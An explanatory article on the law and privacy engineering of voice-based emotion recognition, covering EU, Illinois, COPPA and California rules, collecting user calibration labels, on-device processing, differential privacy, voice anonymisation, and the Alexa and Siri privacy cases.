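Using emotion data can be illegal even when the data does not fall into a special category. In the Budapest Bank case, the Hungarian regulator treated emotion data from customers' and employees' voices as ordinary personal data but still ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions.

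Health data includes personal data that reveals someone's physical or mental health. A single "sad" label probably does not qualify, but a month of unusually low, slow speech that the company interprets as possible depression almost certainly does. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that data revealing a sensitive fact only indirectly can belong to a special category. The law is uncertain for cases between the single label and the month-long pattern. A builder who does not want to hold health data can reduce the risk by deleting old scores and not looking for long-term decline.

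Valid consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. For special categories of personal data, it must also be explicit, so continuing to talk to the device is not enough. The company must be able to prove that the user agreed, and must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. Consent to replies adapted to the user's emotional state does not cover training a model on the recordings, which is a separate purpose. If the assistant works without emotion recognition, users who refuse it should still be able to use the rest of the product. Employees can rarely give valid consent to monitoring, because they may fear the consequences of refusing.

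### Illinois and the meaning of "voiceprint"

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers identifiers including fingerprints, face geometry and voiceprints. Before collecting one, a private company must state in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release, which can be electronic. It must publish a deletion schedule and destroy the data once the data has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Since 2024, repeated collection of the same identifier from one person by the same method counts as a single violation.

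An employer may make signing the release a condition of employment, but under the GDPR such pressure would normally invalidate consent.

The Act does not define "voiceprint", and courts have not settled whether the Act covers voice features that do not identify anyone. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court in California ruled that the Act covers only data capable of identifying a person. That case concerned faces, but under the same reasoning the Act would not cover a system that keeps only average pitch and loudness. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's* (2022), a federal judge in Illinois let a claim proceed over a drive-through assistant that allegedly analysed customers' pitch, volume and duration of speech. The judge did not decide whether McDonald's had broken the law.

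It is safer to assume that stored encoder vectors could be voiceprints. The court in *Zellmer* asked whether the data could identify someone, so a promise never to use the vectors to identify people may not be enough.

### Children's privacy in the United States

The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to online services that are directed at children under 13 or that know they are collecting personal information from them. These services generally need verifiable consent from a parent to collect this information. It includes recordings of a child's voice and mood scores linked to the child's account.

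The Federal Trade Commission amended its rule under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 2025 and gave most companies until April 2026 to comply. The rule's definition of personal information now includes voiceprints and other biometric identifiers that can be used to recognise someone. The Commission had also proposed including any "data derived from voice data", but dropped this from the final version. Pitch measurements are therefore not automatically biometric identifiers, though a company that links them to a child still needs a parent's consent.

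A narrow exception allows a service to record a child's request without parental consent if it uses the recording only to answer the request and then deletes it immediately. Storing the child's usual pitch as a baseline goes beyond answering the request. A service needs separate consent from the parent to send recordings to another company to train that company's AI.

### California's ban on reading workers' emotions

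California's Assembly Bill 1883, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, forbids employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state". The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), sets no start date, so the law should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California laws.

California's ban on predicting emotions probably covers software that infers anger from emails or call transcripts, because the law's definition of a surveillance tool includes anything that collects employees' communications. The EU ban does not cover such software. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (Associated Press, in ABC News, 2026) describes the California ban as applying to predictions from biometric data, but the law's text has no such limit.

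The law does not prevent employers from using surveillance tools "to ensure safety", but it is not clear whether they may use those tools to infer emotions. The law has no medical exception, though it exempts some aircraft, military and space work where federal rules or contracts require surveillance.

The penalty is up to $500 for each violation. The text does not specify whether scoring one employee on 40 calls is one violation or 40, so the maximum penalty could be $500 or $20,000. It names the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors as enforcers. The penalty may be paid to the employee, but the text does not clearly allow employees to sue on their own.

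An older California law, which is also relevant to customers, requires a person's written consent before anyone uses voice stress patterns to judge whether that person is telling the truth.

### Three products

Suppose a company sells three products that use the same audio model: a home assistant, a tool that scores call-centre staff on how cheerful they sound, and a talking toy that responds to a child's mood.

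| | Home assistant | Staff scoring | Toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban | No, in private use | Yes | Only in schools and other education |
| EU emotion notice | Yes, if the company is the deployer | Does not legalise it | Yes, if the company is the deployer |
| EU high-risk duties | From December 2027 | Irrelevant while banned | From December 2027 |
| GDPR consent | Explicit for voice identification or health data | Rarely valid | From a parent, for younger children |
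| Illinois release | If it stores voiceprints | If it stores voiceprints | From a parent, if it stores voiceprints |
| COPPA | If the company knows a child under 13 is using it | No | Yes, for children under 13 |
| California's AB 1883 | No | Yes, from January 2027 | No |

The home assistant is legal in all these places, but keeping the analysis private does not exempt it from the EU's high-risk rules. The Commission's draft guidelines classify a smartwatch that monitors mood as high-risk even if only the wearer sees the results.

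It can be hard to say who must tell people that a voice system is inferring their emotions. Someone who uses the system at home for purely personal reasons has no duty to inform guests. If the company that provides the system runs the emotion model on its own servers and decides how to use the results, it is probably a deployer and must inform them itself. If everything runs on the owner's device, perhaps nobody has to. The company should still explain the feature during set-up and give guests an easy way to turn it off.

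The staff-scoring tool is illegal in the EU. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists call centres that track employees' anger by voice as an example of what the ban covers. The law firm Wiggin notes that the Commission's guidance makes an exception for systems used only to train staff, provided the results don't reach human resources or affect the employee's job. Relying on this exception is risky because the Act doesn't contain it.

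The company could instead analyse customers' voices. Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines* reports that this is outside the ban if the system does not track employees' emotions at the same time. Since both people are on the same call, the software should receive the customer's voice on a separate channel and never score the employee's. A supervisor who ranked staff by customers' anger scores would still have to justify the monitoring under data protection law, even though they would not necessarily be inferring the employees' emotions.

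**The toy** needs the most care. In the EU, children need a parent's consent to use online services until they reach an age between 13 and 16, depending on the country. The toy's maker must also make sure the child knows the toy is an AI, unless this is obvious, and the Commission wants such notices to be child-friendly. A sentence in the parents' manual would not be enough for a five-year-old.

If the toy's AI also performs a safety function, it may be subject to further duties under product-safety law from August 2028. That date should not delay the emotion-recognition duties, which come from a different part of the Act. A mood feature that is legal in a child's bedroom becomes illegal when a teacher uses it to monitor a class.

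## Collecting a user's voice data after purchase

NTT's speech language model worked best with seven labelled clips from each person. A company whose product adapts in the same way has to collect those clips after the customer has bought it. The company can run a set-up session, ask short questions during use, or keep the corrections that users make unprompted. Each method gives an unrepresentative sample of the person's normal speech, and each produces data that the company has to protect and eventually delete.

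### Three sources of labels

The figures in this table are rough estimates for four weeks of use.

| | Set-up session | Questions during use | Unprompted corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the user | About five minutes, once | 56 interruptions of a few seconds | Little, but only after a visible mistake |
| Labels | 7 or more | About 22 | About 7 |
| Emotions it misses | Those the user can't or won't act | Rare ones, and those that stop people answering | Any the system failed to notice |
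| Bias | Exaggerated emotion | Too many neutral labels | Nearly all "not annoyed" |

In a set-up session, the user says a few sentences as if angry, pleased, sad and so on, and each clip is labelled with the emotion the user was asked to act. Some users will not want to act out anger while their family listens, and few people can produce convincing fear on request. Ihori and colleagues designed their model to accept any mixture of clips, partly because builders often cannot collect every emotion from a user in advance.

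Acted clips may also differ from how the user sounds when feeling real emotions. Dong and colleagues trained a model on IEMOCAP's scripted scenes and tested it on the improvised ones, which are closer to natural speech. It picked the correct emotion out of four 51.3% of the time, and the best of 11 methods for adapting it without labels raised this only to 51.5%. The study adapted a general model rather than one calibrated to a single person, and actors performed both kinds of scene. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that software can adapt from acted to ordinary speech without labels from ordinary use.

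A builder can get those labels by asking users questions during use, but what the labels mean depends on the wording. The answer to "Did you sound annoyed just then?" is the user's opinion of their own voice, while the answer to "Were you annoyed?" is a report of a feeling. In the MuSE recordings described earlier, felt and perceived arousal were almost unrelated, so a builder should choose one question and use it throughout. The question about feeling is probably easier to answer, since people rarely listen to their own tone. With either question, a "no" does not reveal what the user did feel, so it is more useful to ask "Were you calmer than usual, about the same, or more worked up?", where every answer gives some information.

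Corrections require the least effort from the user, but they are the most one-sided source of labels. Suppose someone speaks to an assistant 50 times a day and is annoyed in 5% of those utterances. Over four weeks, that person produces 1,400 utterances, 70 of them annoyed. A model with the call-centre example's 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity would detect 49 of the 70 and raise 133 false alarms. If the user objects to one false alarm in 20, the company gets about seven labels, all of them "not annoyed". The 21 missed cases produce no labels because the user has nothing to object to. A model trained only on these corrections would learn never to detect annoyance.

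It would be a mistake to treat silence as agreement, because most people who get an oddly short reply will carry on with what they were doing.

### The label budget

Two questions a day for four weeks, with a 40% response rate, give

2 × 28 × 0.4 = 22.4 labels

If 80% of the user's speech is neutral, about 18 of these labels will be neutral and four or five will cover all the other emotions. If 5% is annoyed, users will supply an average of 1.1 annoyed labels each, and about a third of users will supply none. Collecting five annoyed labels from one user would take an average of 125 days.

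The response rate may also depend on the emotion. If annoyed users answer only 20% of the questions, the expected number of annoyed labels falls to 0.6, and the data will make annoyance look about half as common as it is.

Asking users only when the model flags possible annoyance helps, but it creates another bias. If 27% of the model's alerts are correct, as in the call-centre example, about six of 22 answers will report annoyance. But users are never asked about annoyance the model misses, so someone whose voice stays flat when they are angry will supply the fewest useful labels, even though that person needs calibration most. A reasonable compromise is to choose half of the moments at random and half from the model's alerts. This gives three or four labels of annoyance, and the random half shows how often the model misses it.

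The system should finish the task before asking a question, and should stop asking for a week if the user ignores several questions in a row. It should also leave the minute or so of speech after a question out of the baseline, since the question may have irritated the user.

These numbers suggest a slow timetable. It assumes that the emotion model runs on the device.

| When | What the device does | What the company receives |
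|---|---|---|
| Before the user opts in | Uses the general model and stores nothing | Nothing |
| First month after opting in | Builds a baseline of pitch, loudness and rate | Nothing |
| Second month | Asks up to two questions a day and keeps the labelled clips | Nothing |
| End of second month | Compares the general and calibrated versions | Which version did better, with added noise |
| Later | Asks a few questions every few months and deletes old clips | The same, at most once a year |

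If calibration uses the first 12 labels, only about ten remain for the test, so the company has to combine the results from many devices. The company can offer an optional set-up session to users who want results sooner. Preferably, it would mark the clips from that session as acted so that the system can drop them once it has real ones.

### Asking for consent

The product should ask for consent separately from the purchase and the general terms, and collection should stay off until the user turns it on. A good time to ask is after a week or two of use, when the user knows what the product does and can judge whether a better guess at their mood would be useful. The screen can be short: "Allow this device to learn how your voice changes with your mood? Recordings stay on this device for 90 days. You can delete them at any time, and everything else works the same if you say no."

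Users should be able to choose separately for each use of their voice data. A user might accept a baseline on the device but not questions, or might let a company train on recordings but not let its employees listen to them. Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy* describes a single switch that covers both training and human review, for Siri, dictation and translation together. The switch is off unless the user opts in, and *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* adds that Apple otherwise doesn't store the audio. But the choice someone makes when setting up an iPhone also applies to connected devices they later set up with it, so a choice made for one person's phone can extend to a speaker in a room that several people use. An emotion feature should ask again for each device.

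Users who refuse calibration must go without it, which is fair, but they should not lose any unrelated function. This can be hard to arrange. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, people who choose not to save any voice recordings lose voice ID, which recognises who is speaking. Voice ID needs some record of the voice, but a company could keep that record on the device without saving other recordings.

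Even when a company asks properly for consent, people agree to screens they have not read, and nobody can predict what a future model will infer from an old recording. The people who opt in will also differ from those who don't, so if 5% of owners volunteer, good results for them are weak evidence of good results for the other 95%.

### Keeping the data on the device

If the emotion model runs on the device, no recording has to leave the home for calibration. If recordings stay there, the company cannot leak them and its employees cannot listen to them. But other people in the home might still access the data. A dated record of when someone sounded angry or miserable could be dangerous if a controlling partner saw it. A device can avoid keeping this record by updating the baseline's averages and discarding the individual scores, though it cannot recalculate the averages later.

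A company can also change where voice recordings are processed after it sells a device. Until 28 March 2025, some Amazon Echo speakers had a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". In an email quoted by BGR (2025), Amazon said it was ending the setting because new generative AI features "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". SecurityWeek reports that the setting was available on only three models, to customers in the United States using English, and that Amazon said under 0.03% of customers used it. That figure is a poor measure of how many people would want local processing, since most owners never had the option.

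Amazon moved the affected users to the "Don't save recordings" setting, under which it deletes the audio after processing the request. But it still receives the audio, and according to its current privacy page, it keeps the transcripts for 30 days after the last request in a conversation. Amazon did not mention emotion in its explanation, but a company can analyse a speaker's tone once it receives the audio.

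A builder who advertises local processing should treat it as part of what the customer bought. If a new feature requires cloud processing, customers should be able to decline it and keep the old version. Voice baselines and clips collected while the builder promised local processing should stay on the device unless the customer agrees to move them.

### What features and model updates reveal

If a system stores only measurements such as average pitch and speaking rate instead of audio, nobody can recover the user's words from them. But in a household of four, average pitch may be enough to tell who was speaking, and a series of measurements can still reveal that someone had a bad month.

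Deleting the names from a store of speech-encoder vectors does not make it anonymous, because the vectors can still show which clips come from the same speaker. For their fairness experiment, Chou and colleagues tried to group clips by speaker without using names. They used a published speaker-recognition model to turn each clip into a vector of 192 numbers, then grouped similar vectors automatically. For more than 80% of the MSP-Podcast speakers, the clips fell into a single group. The method worked less well on IEMOCAP, where only about half of a speaker's clips ended up together, possibly because the vectors also changed with emotion.

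These vectors came from a model built to identify people, so they are close to the worst case. But Chou and colleagues also plotted the 16-number vectors inside their emotion model for two randomly chosen speakers, and each person's clips formed a separate cluster. After training with a penalty on differences between speakers, the clusters overlapped. Two speakers are only an illustration, but the plot suggests that even a small emotion vector can carry identity, and that training can reduce how much it carries.

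Nobody can listen to a stored feature vector to check a suspicious label, and a new encoder cannot use vectors from an old one. A sensible arrangement is to keep the few labelled clips as audio on the device, and only summary measurements of everything else.

Federated learning lets a company improve its shared model without collecting recordings. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own clips and sends back an update, which contains the changes to the weights, and a server averages the updates from many devices. The updates depend on the clips, so they can leak information about the speaker. In experiments published in 2021, Tiantian Feng and colleagues at the University of Southern California trained emotion recognisers this way on three sets of acted speech and showed that someone who obtains a participant's update can infer that person's gender. This is a mild leak, since gender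 is usually audible in speech, but the participants had sent no audio. Cryptographic methods can hide individual updates so that the server learns only their sum.

Averaging also favours changes that help most participants, so the shared model does little for someone with an unusual voice. Federated learning therefore complements personal calibration but does not replace it.

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from a result. Suppose D and D′ are two sets of data that differ only in one person's contribution, and M is the procedure that produces the result s. Then M is differentially private if, for every possible result,

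P(M(D) = s) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) = s)

A smaller ε gives more privacy. At the end of the second month in the timetable above, each device could report which version did better, sending the true answer with probability ¾ and the opposite answer otherwise. Any report is then at most three times as likely under one true answer as under the other, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. The company can still estimate the overall share of devices on which the calibrated version did better. If 55% of reports favour that version, the true share is about (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 60%.

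With 10,000 devices, the margin of error is about two percentage points. With 100 devices belonging to people with Parkinson's disease, it is about 20 points, twice what it would be without the noise. The noise therefore reduces accuracy most for small groups. When a company applies the same idea to model updates, it first shrinks unusually large updates, which unusual voices may well produce.

The protection also weakens with each additional report. Twelve monthly reports with fresh noise could together be 3¹², or more than 500,000, times as likely under one truth as under the other, which is almost no protection. In a 2022 experiment with emotion recognisers, Feng and colleagues similarly found that added noise reduced the leak when the attacker had one update from a participant, but worked less well when the attacker had several. Differential privacy also cannot protect a calibrated model,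 because that model is meant to depend on one person's data.

### How much emotion survives anonymisation

Voice anonymisation changes a recording so that it seems to come from someone else. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 competition in which systems had to hide the speaker's identity while preserving the words and the emotion. One intended use is to let call centres send recordings to outside companies for analysis.

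The organisers measured privacy by simulating an attacker who has a few recordings of each person and a copy of the anonymiser. The attacker anonymises those recordings and many others, trains a speaker-recognition model on the results, and tries to match new anonymised clips to people. The score is the equal error rate, which is the attacker's error rate when false matches between different speakers are as frequent as missed matches for the same speaker. A rate of 50% means the attacker is guessing, and 0% means perfect recognition. To measure emotion, the organisers ran a recogniser on anonymised IEMOCAP clips and averaged its recall across four emotions.

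*NPU-NTU System for Voice Privacy 2024 Challenge* (2024) reports results for one challenge entry at two settings. The stronger setting hid speakers better, with an equal error rate of 40.5% on test recordings, compared with 37.0% for the milder one. Emotion recall was slightly lower at the stronger setting, but still higher than with the challenge organisers' own anonymisers. At the milder setting, a speech recogniser got 2.7% of words wrong, up from 1.9% on the original speech.

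The privacy figures depend on the strength of the attack used to measure them. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025), teams attacked several of the 2024 systems, and the best attackers achieved equal error rates 25 to 44% lower than the organisers' standard attack did. A reduction of that size would lower a 40% rate to between 22 and 30%.

The danger grows if the attacker knows that several clips come from one person. At an equal error rate of 25%, a match is three times as likely for the right person as for a wrong one. If eight of ten clips match a person and two don't, the combined likelihood ratio for that person is 3⁶, or 729 to 1, assuming the errors are independent. They will not be fully independent, so the real ratio would be lower. Even so, a company should not store anonymised clips under a common account number.

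The challenge measured privacy on recordings of people reading audiobooks and emotion on IEMOCAP's recordings of actors, so it doesn't show how easily someone can be identified from anonymised emotional speech. The emotion scores may also exaggerate how much emotional information anonymisation removes, because the recogniser was trained only on original recordings and may have been less accurate on artificial voices. A builder can check this by asking listeners to judge the emotion in anonymised clips. Anonymising the voice also leaves the words unchanged, so a clip in which the speaker gives their name and address still identifies them.

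Anonymising a user's recordings makes them unsuitable for calibration, because it removes the usual pitch and personal habits that a baseline should capture. Anonymisation is useful mainly for improving a shared model with clips that users have agreed to donate.

### Deletion and the Alexa case

Every recording should have an expiry date, and the default setting matters more than the options users can choose. In 2023 the US government sued Amazon over Alexa. The Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) alleges that more than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles, and that Amazon kept their recordings and transcripts indefinitely unless a parent deleted them, even if a child had not used the profile for years. In 2019, according to the complaint, Amazon added an option to delete recordings automatically after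 three or 18 months, but left indefinite storage as the default.

Amazon said it kept the recordings to answer requests, let parents review them, and improve Alexa. The government replied that answering a request takes a few seconds, and that neither of the other purposes requires keeping recordings forever. A builder can likewise ask how long each item of data is needed. Calibration might need a labelled clip for three to six months, until newer ones replace it, and an unanswered clip for perhaps an hour.

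A company also has to delete every copy of a user's data. Until mid-2019, according to the complaint, Amazon deleted the audio when users asked but kept the transcripts and used them to improve its products. The transcripts disappeared from the user's screen, so the deletion looked complete. Amazon also repeatedly failed to delete location data from secondary stores. It first found that problem in February 2018 and was still finding deletion errors in early 2022. For an emotion feature, the copies would include transcripts, scores, vectors, baselines and backups. A company offering this feature should regularly test deletion by creating an account, deleting it and searching every store for what remains.

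Employee access to recordings also needs limits. For about a year, 30,000 Amazon employees could access users' recordings, and roughly half of them had no business reason to.

Amazon settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The Justice Department announced a $25 million civil penalty when the court entered the order. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023), as proposed to the court, requires Amazon to find child profiles unused for 18 months and delete their personal information within 90 days, unless a parent asks to keep it or the child starts using the profile again.

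When the FTC announced the case, it said that companies may not keep children's data forever, "and certainly not to train their algorithms". The order is narrower. Amazon may not use data to build or improve models after deleting it, but it may keep using models it had already built. The order treats inferences drawn from voice recordings the same way, so if Amazon had calculated an adult's mood scores before deleting the recordings, the order would apparently not stop it from using the scores. The order also doesn't cover recordings that Amazon cannot reasonably link to other personal information. This exception looks risky for voices because software can easily group them by speaker.

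Amazon's privacy page describes similar limits today. The company may keep systems trained on a user's data after deleting the data, and may keep copies no longer linked to the account. It also keeps the transcripts attached to a user's feedback. An emotion feature that stored its corrections in such a feedback system would keep the data a user might most want to delete.

A company can delete a user's data from the adapted model if it plans for this. Erasing the user's example clips or low-rank adapter removes the calibration without changing the shared model. But if the company has trained the shared model on the clips, it can fully remove their influence only by retraining without them. It should either keep personal clips out of shared training or tell users, before they agree, when the next retraining will take effect.

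### Visitors, children and shared homes

The owner of a smart speaker can agree to voice data collection, but a guest who asks it for the weather has not. Accidental recordings make this problem worse, as the Siri case shows. In 2019 Apple apologised after reports that people were listening to Siri recordings for quality checks. Apple's *Improving Siri’s privacy protections* (2019) put the share of requests reviewed at under 0.2%. The company stopped keeping audio by default, made human review opt-in, and allowed only its own employees to listen, but it continued to use transcripts.

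In *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025), a federal judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved a $95 million settlement of a lawsuit over recordings Siri made after being activated by accident. Apple denied any wrongdoing. The *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) also requires Apple to confirm that it has deleted individual Siri recordings from before October 2019 and to explain its opt-in more fully. Owners could claim up to $20 for each of up to five devices if they swore that Siri had activated by accident during a private conversation.

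The plaintiffs originally sought to represent buyers and members of their households, but the settlement covers only owners and purchasers. A visitor or partner who owned no Apple device got nothing, even if they were the one recorded. A company can't rely on lawsuits to learn what it owes to people other than the buyer whom its devices record.

Accidental recordings are especially tempting for emotion researchers because they may capture real arguments and grief, which actors and set-up sessions cannot supply. They are also the recordings people have agreed to least. A system that detects that it was activated by mistake should delete the audio without estimating the speaker's emotion or asking about it.

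A system can exclude visitors by recognising the owner's voice, but this requires storing a voice profile, with the legal consequences described earlier. Even then, if a fifth of the speech comes from other people, and the system accepts 95% of the owner's utterances and 5% of everyone else's, about 1.3% of the stored clips will come from someone else. Relatives often sound alike, so the share could be higher.

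A simpler method for labelled clips is to send the system's question to the owner's phone, beginning with "Was that you?", and delete the clip unless the owner says yes within an hour. The message should not show what the person said, since that would let the owner read other people's requests. For the baseline, the system can use only speech from a personal device or a signed-in session. On a shared speaker without sign-in, it should use the general model for everyone.

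Children need a stricter rule because they can't judge what they are giving away, and their parents may want to know more about their moods than is good for parent or child. The collection feature should stay off on child profiles, and the system should discard clips that sound like a child even when they come through an adult's account. Sometimes losing a clip of an adult with a high voice is acceptable. According to the complaint against Amazon, children's speech is valuable for training because it differs from adults'. A company that needs it can recruit families for a study, with the parents present and a clear end date.

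Under its current opt-in, Apple labels Siri recordings with a random identifier that changes several times an hour and has no link to the user's account. This protects users by making it hard to assemble one person's recordings, but it presumably also makes those recordings hard to find when the person asks Apple to delete them. Apple keeps recordings for up to two years, and possibly longer for the small share that its reviewers have examined. Data that stays on the device avoids this conflict between anonymity and deletion, because the owner can erase it.

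### Whether anyone should collect it

Some critics would reject even a careful version of this plan. People use their tone partly to hide what they feel. The car owner who keeps an even voice out of politeness has chosen what to show, and a system that looks for the annoyance underneath ignores that choice. These critics would also say that a clearer consent screen only makes the practice look respectable, because users can't meaningfully agree to inferences that nobody has yet invented and can't agree on behalf of their guests.

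The opposing view is that refusing to collect data also harms people. Without recordings from ordinary homes, models will keep learning from actors, podcasters and volunteers, and work best for people who sound like them. Even NTT's collection of 800 speakers included only two people in their seventies, both women. If a system keeps labelling someone with Parkinson's disease as sad, its makers need speech from people with the disease to find and fix the problem.

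This is a good argument for collecting more varied speech, but a weaker one for collecting it from customers' homes. An atypical speaker's calibration can stay on the device. To improve the shared model, a company can pay people with atypical voices to take part in recording sessions, where they know the purpose and can stop at any time. An opt-in feature might not reach these speakers, since people are likely to stop using a product that works badly for them. Calibration may not help them much either, since the worst-served speaker in NTT's test gained little from it.

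Chou and colleagues' fairness training uses vectors that come close to identifying people, although it doesn't need their names. On IEMOCAP, it mostly failed to reduce the differences between speakers.

The critics' points about guests and future inferences apply mainly to recordings that leave the home or are kept for years. They apply much less to a baseline that stays on the owner's device and that the owner can erase. Local processing does not resolve objections to the inference itself. The remedy for those is to leave the feature out or let people turn it off completely.

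An assistant that uses emotion only to shorten its replies offers too little benefit to justify sending recordings from people's homes to a company. A communication aid for someone whose flat voice leads others to misread them could justify collecting more voice data, provided that person wants the aid and controls the recordings.
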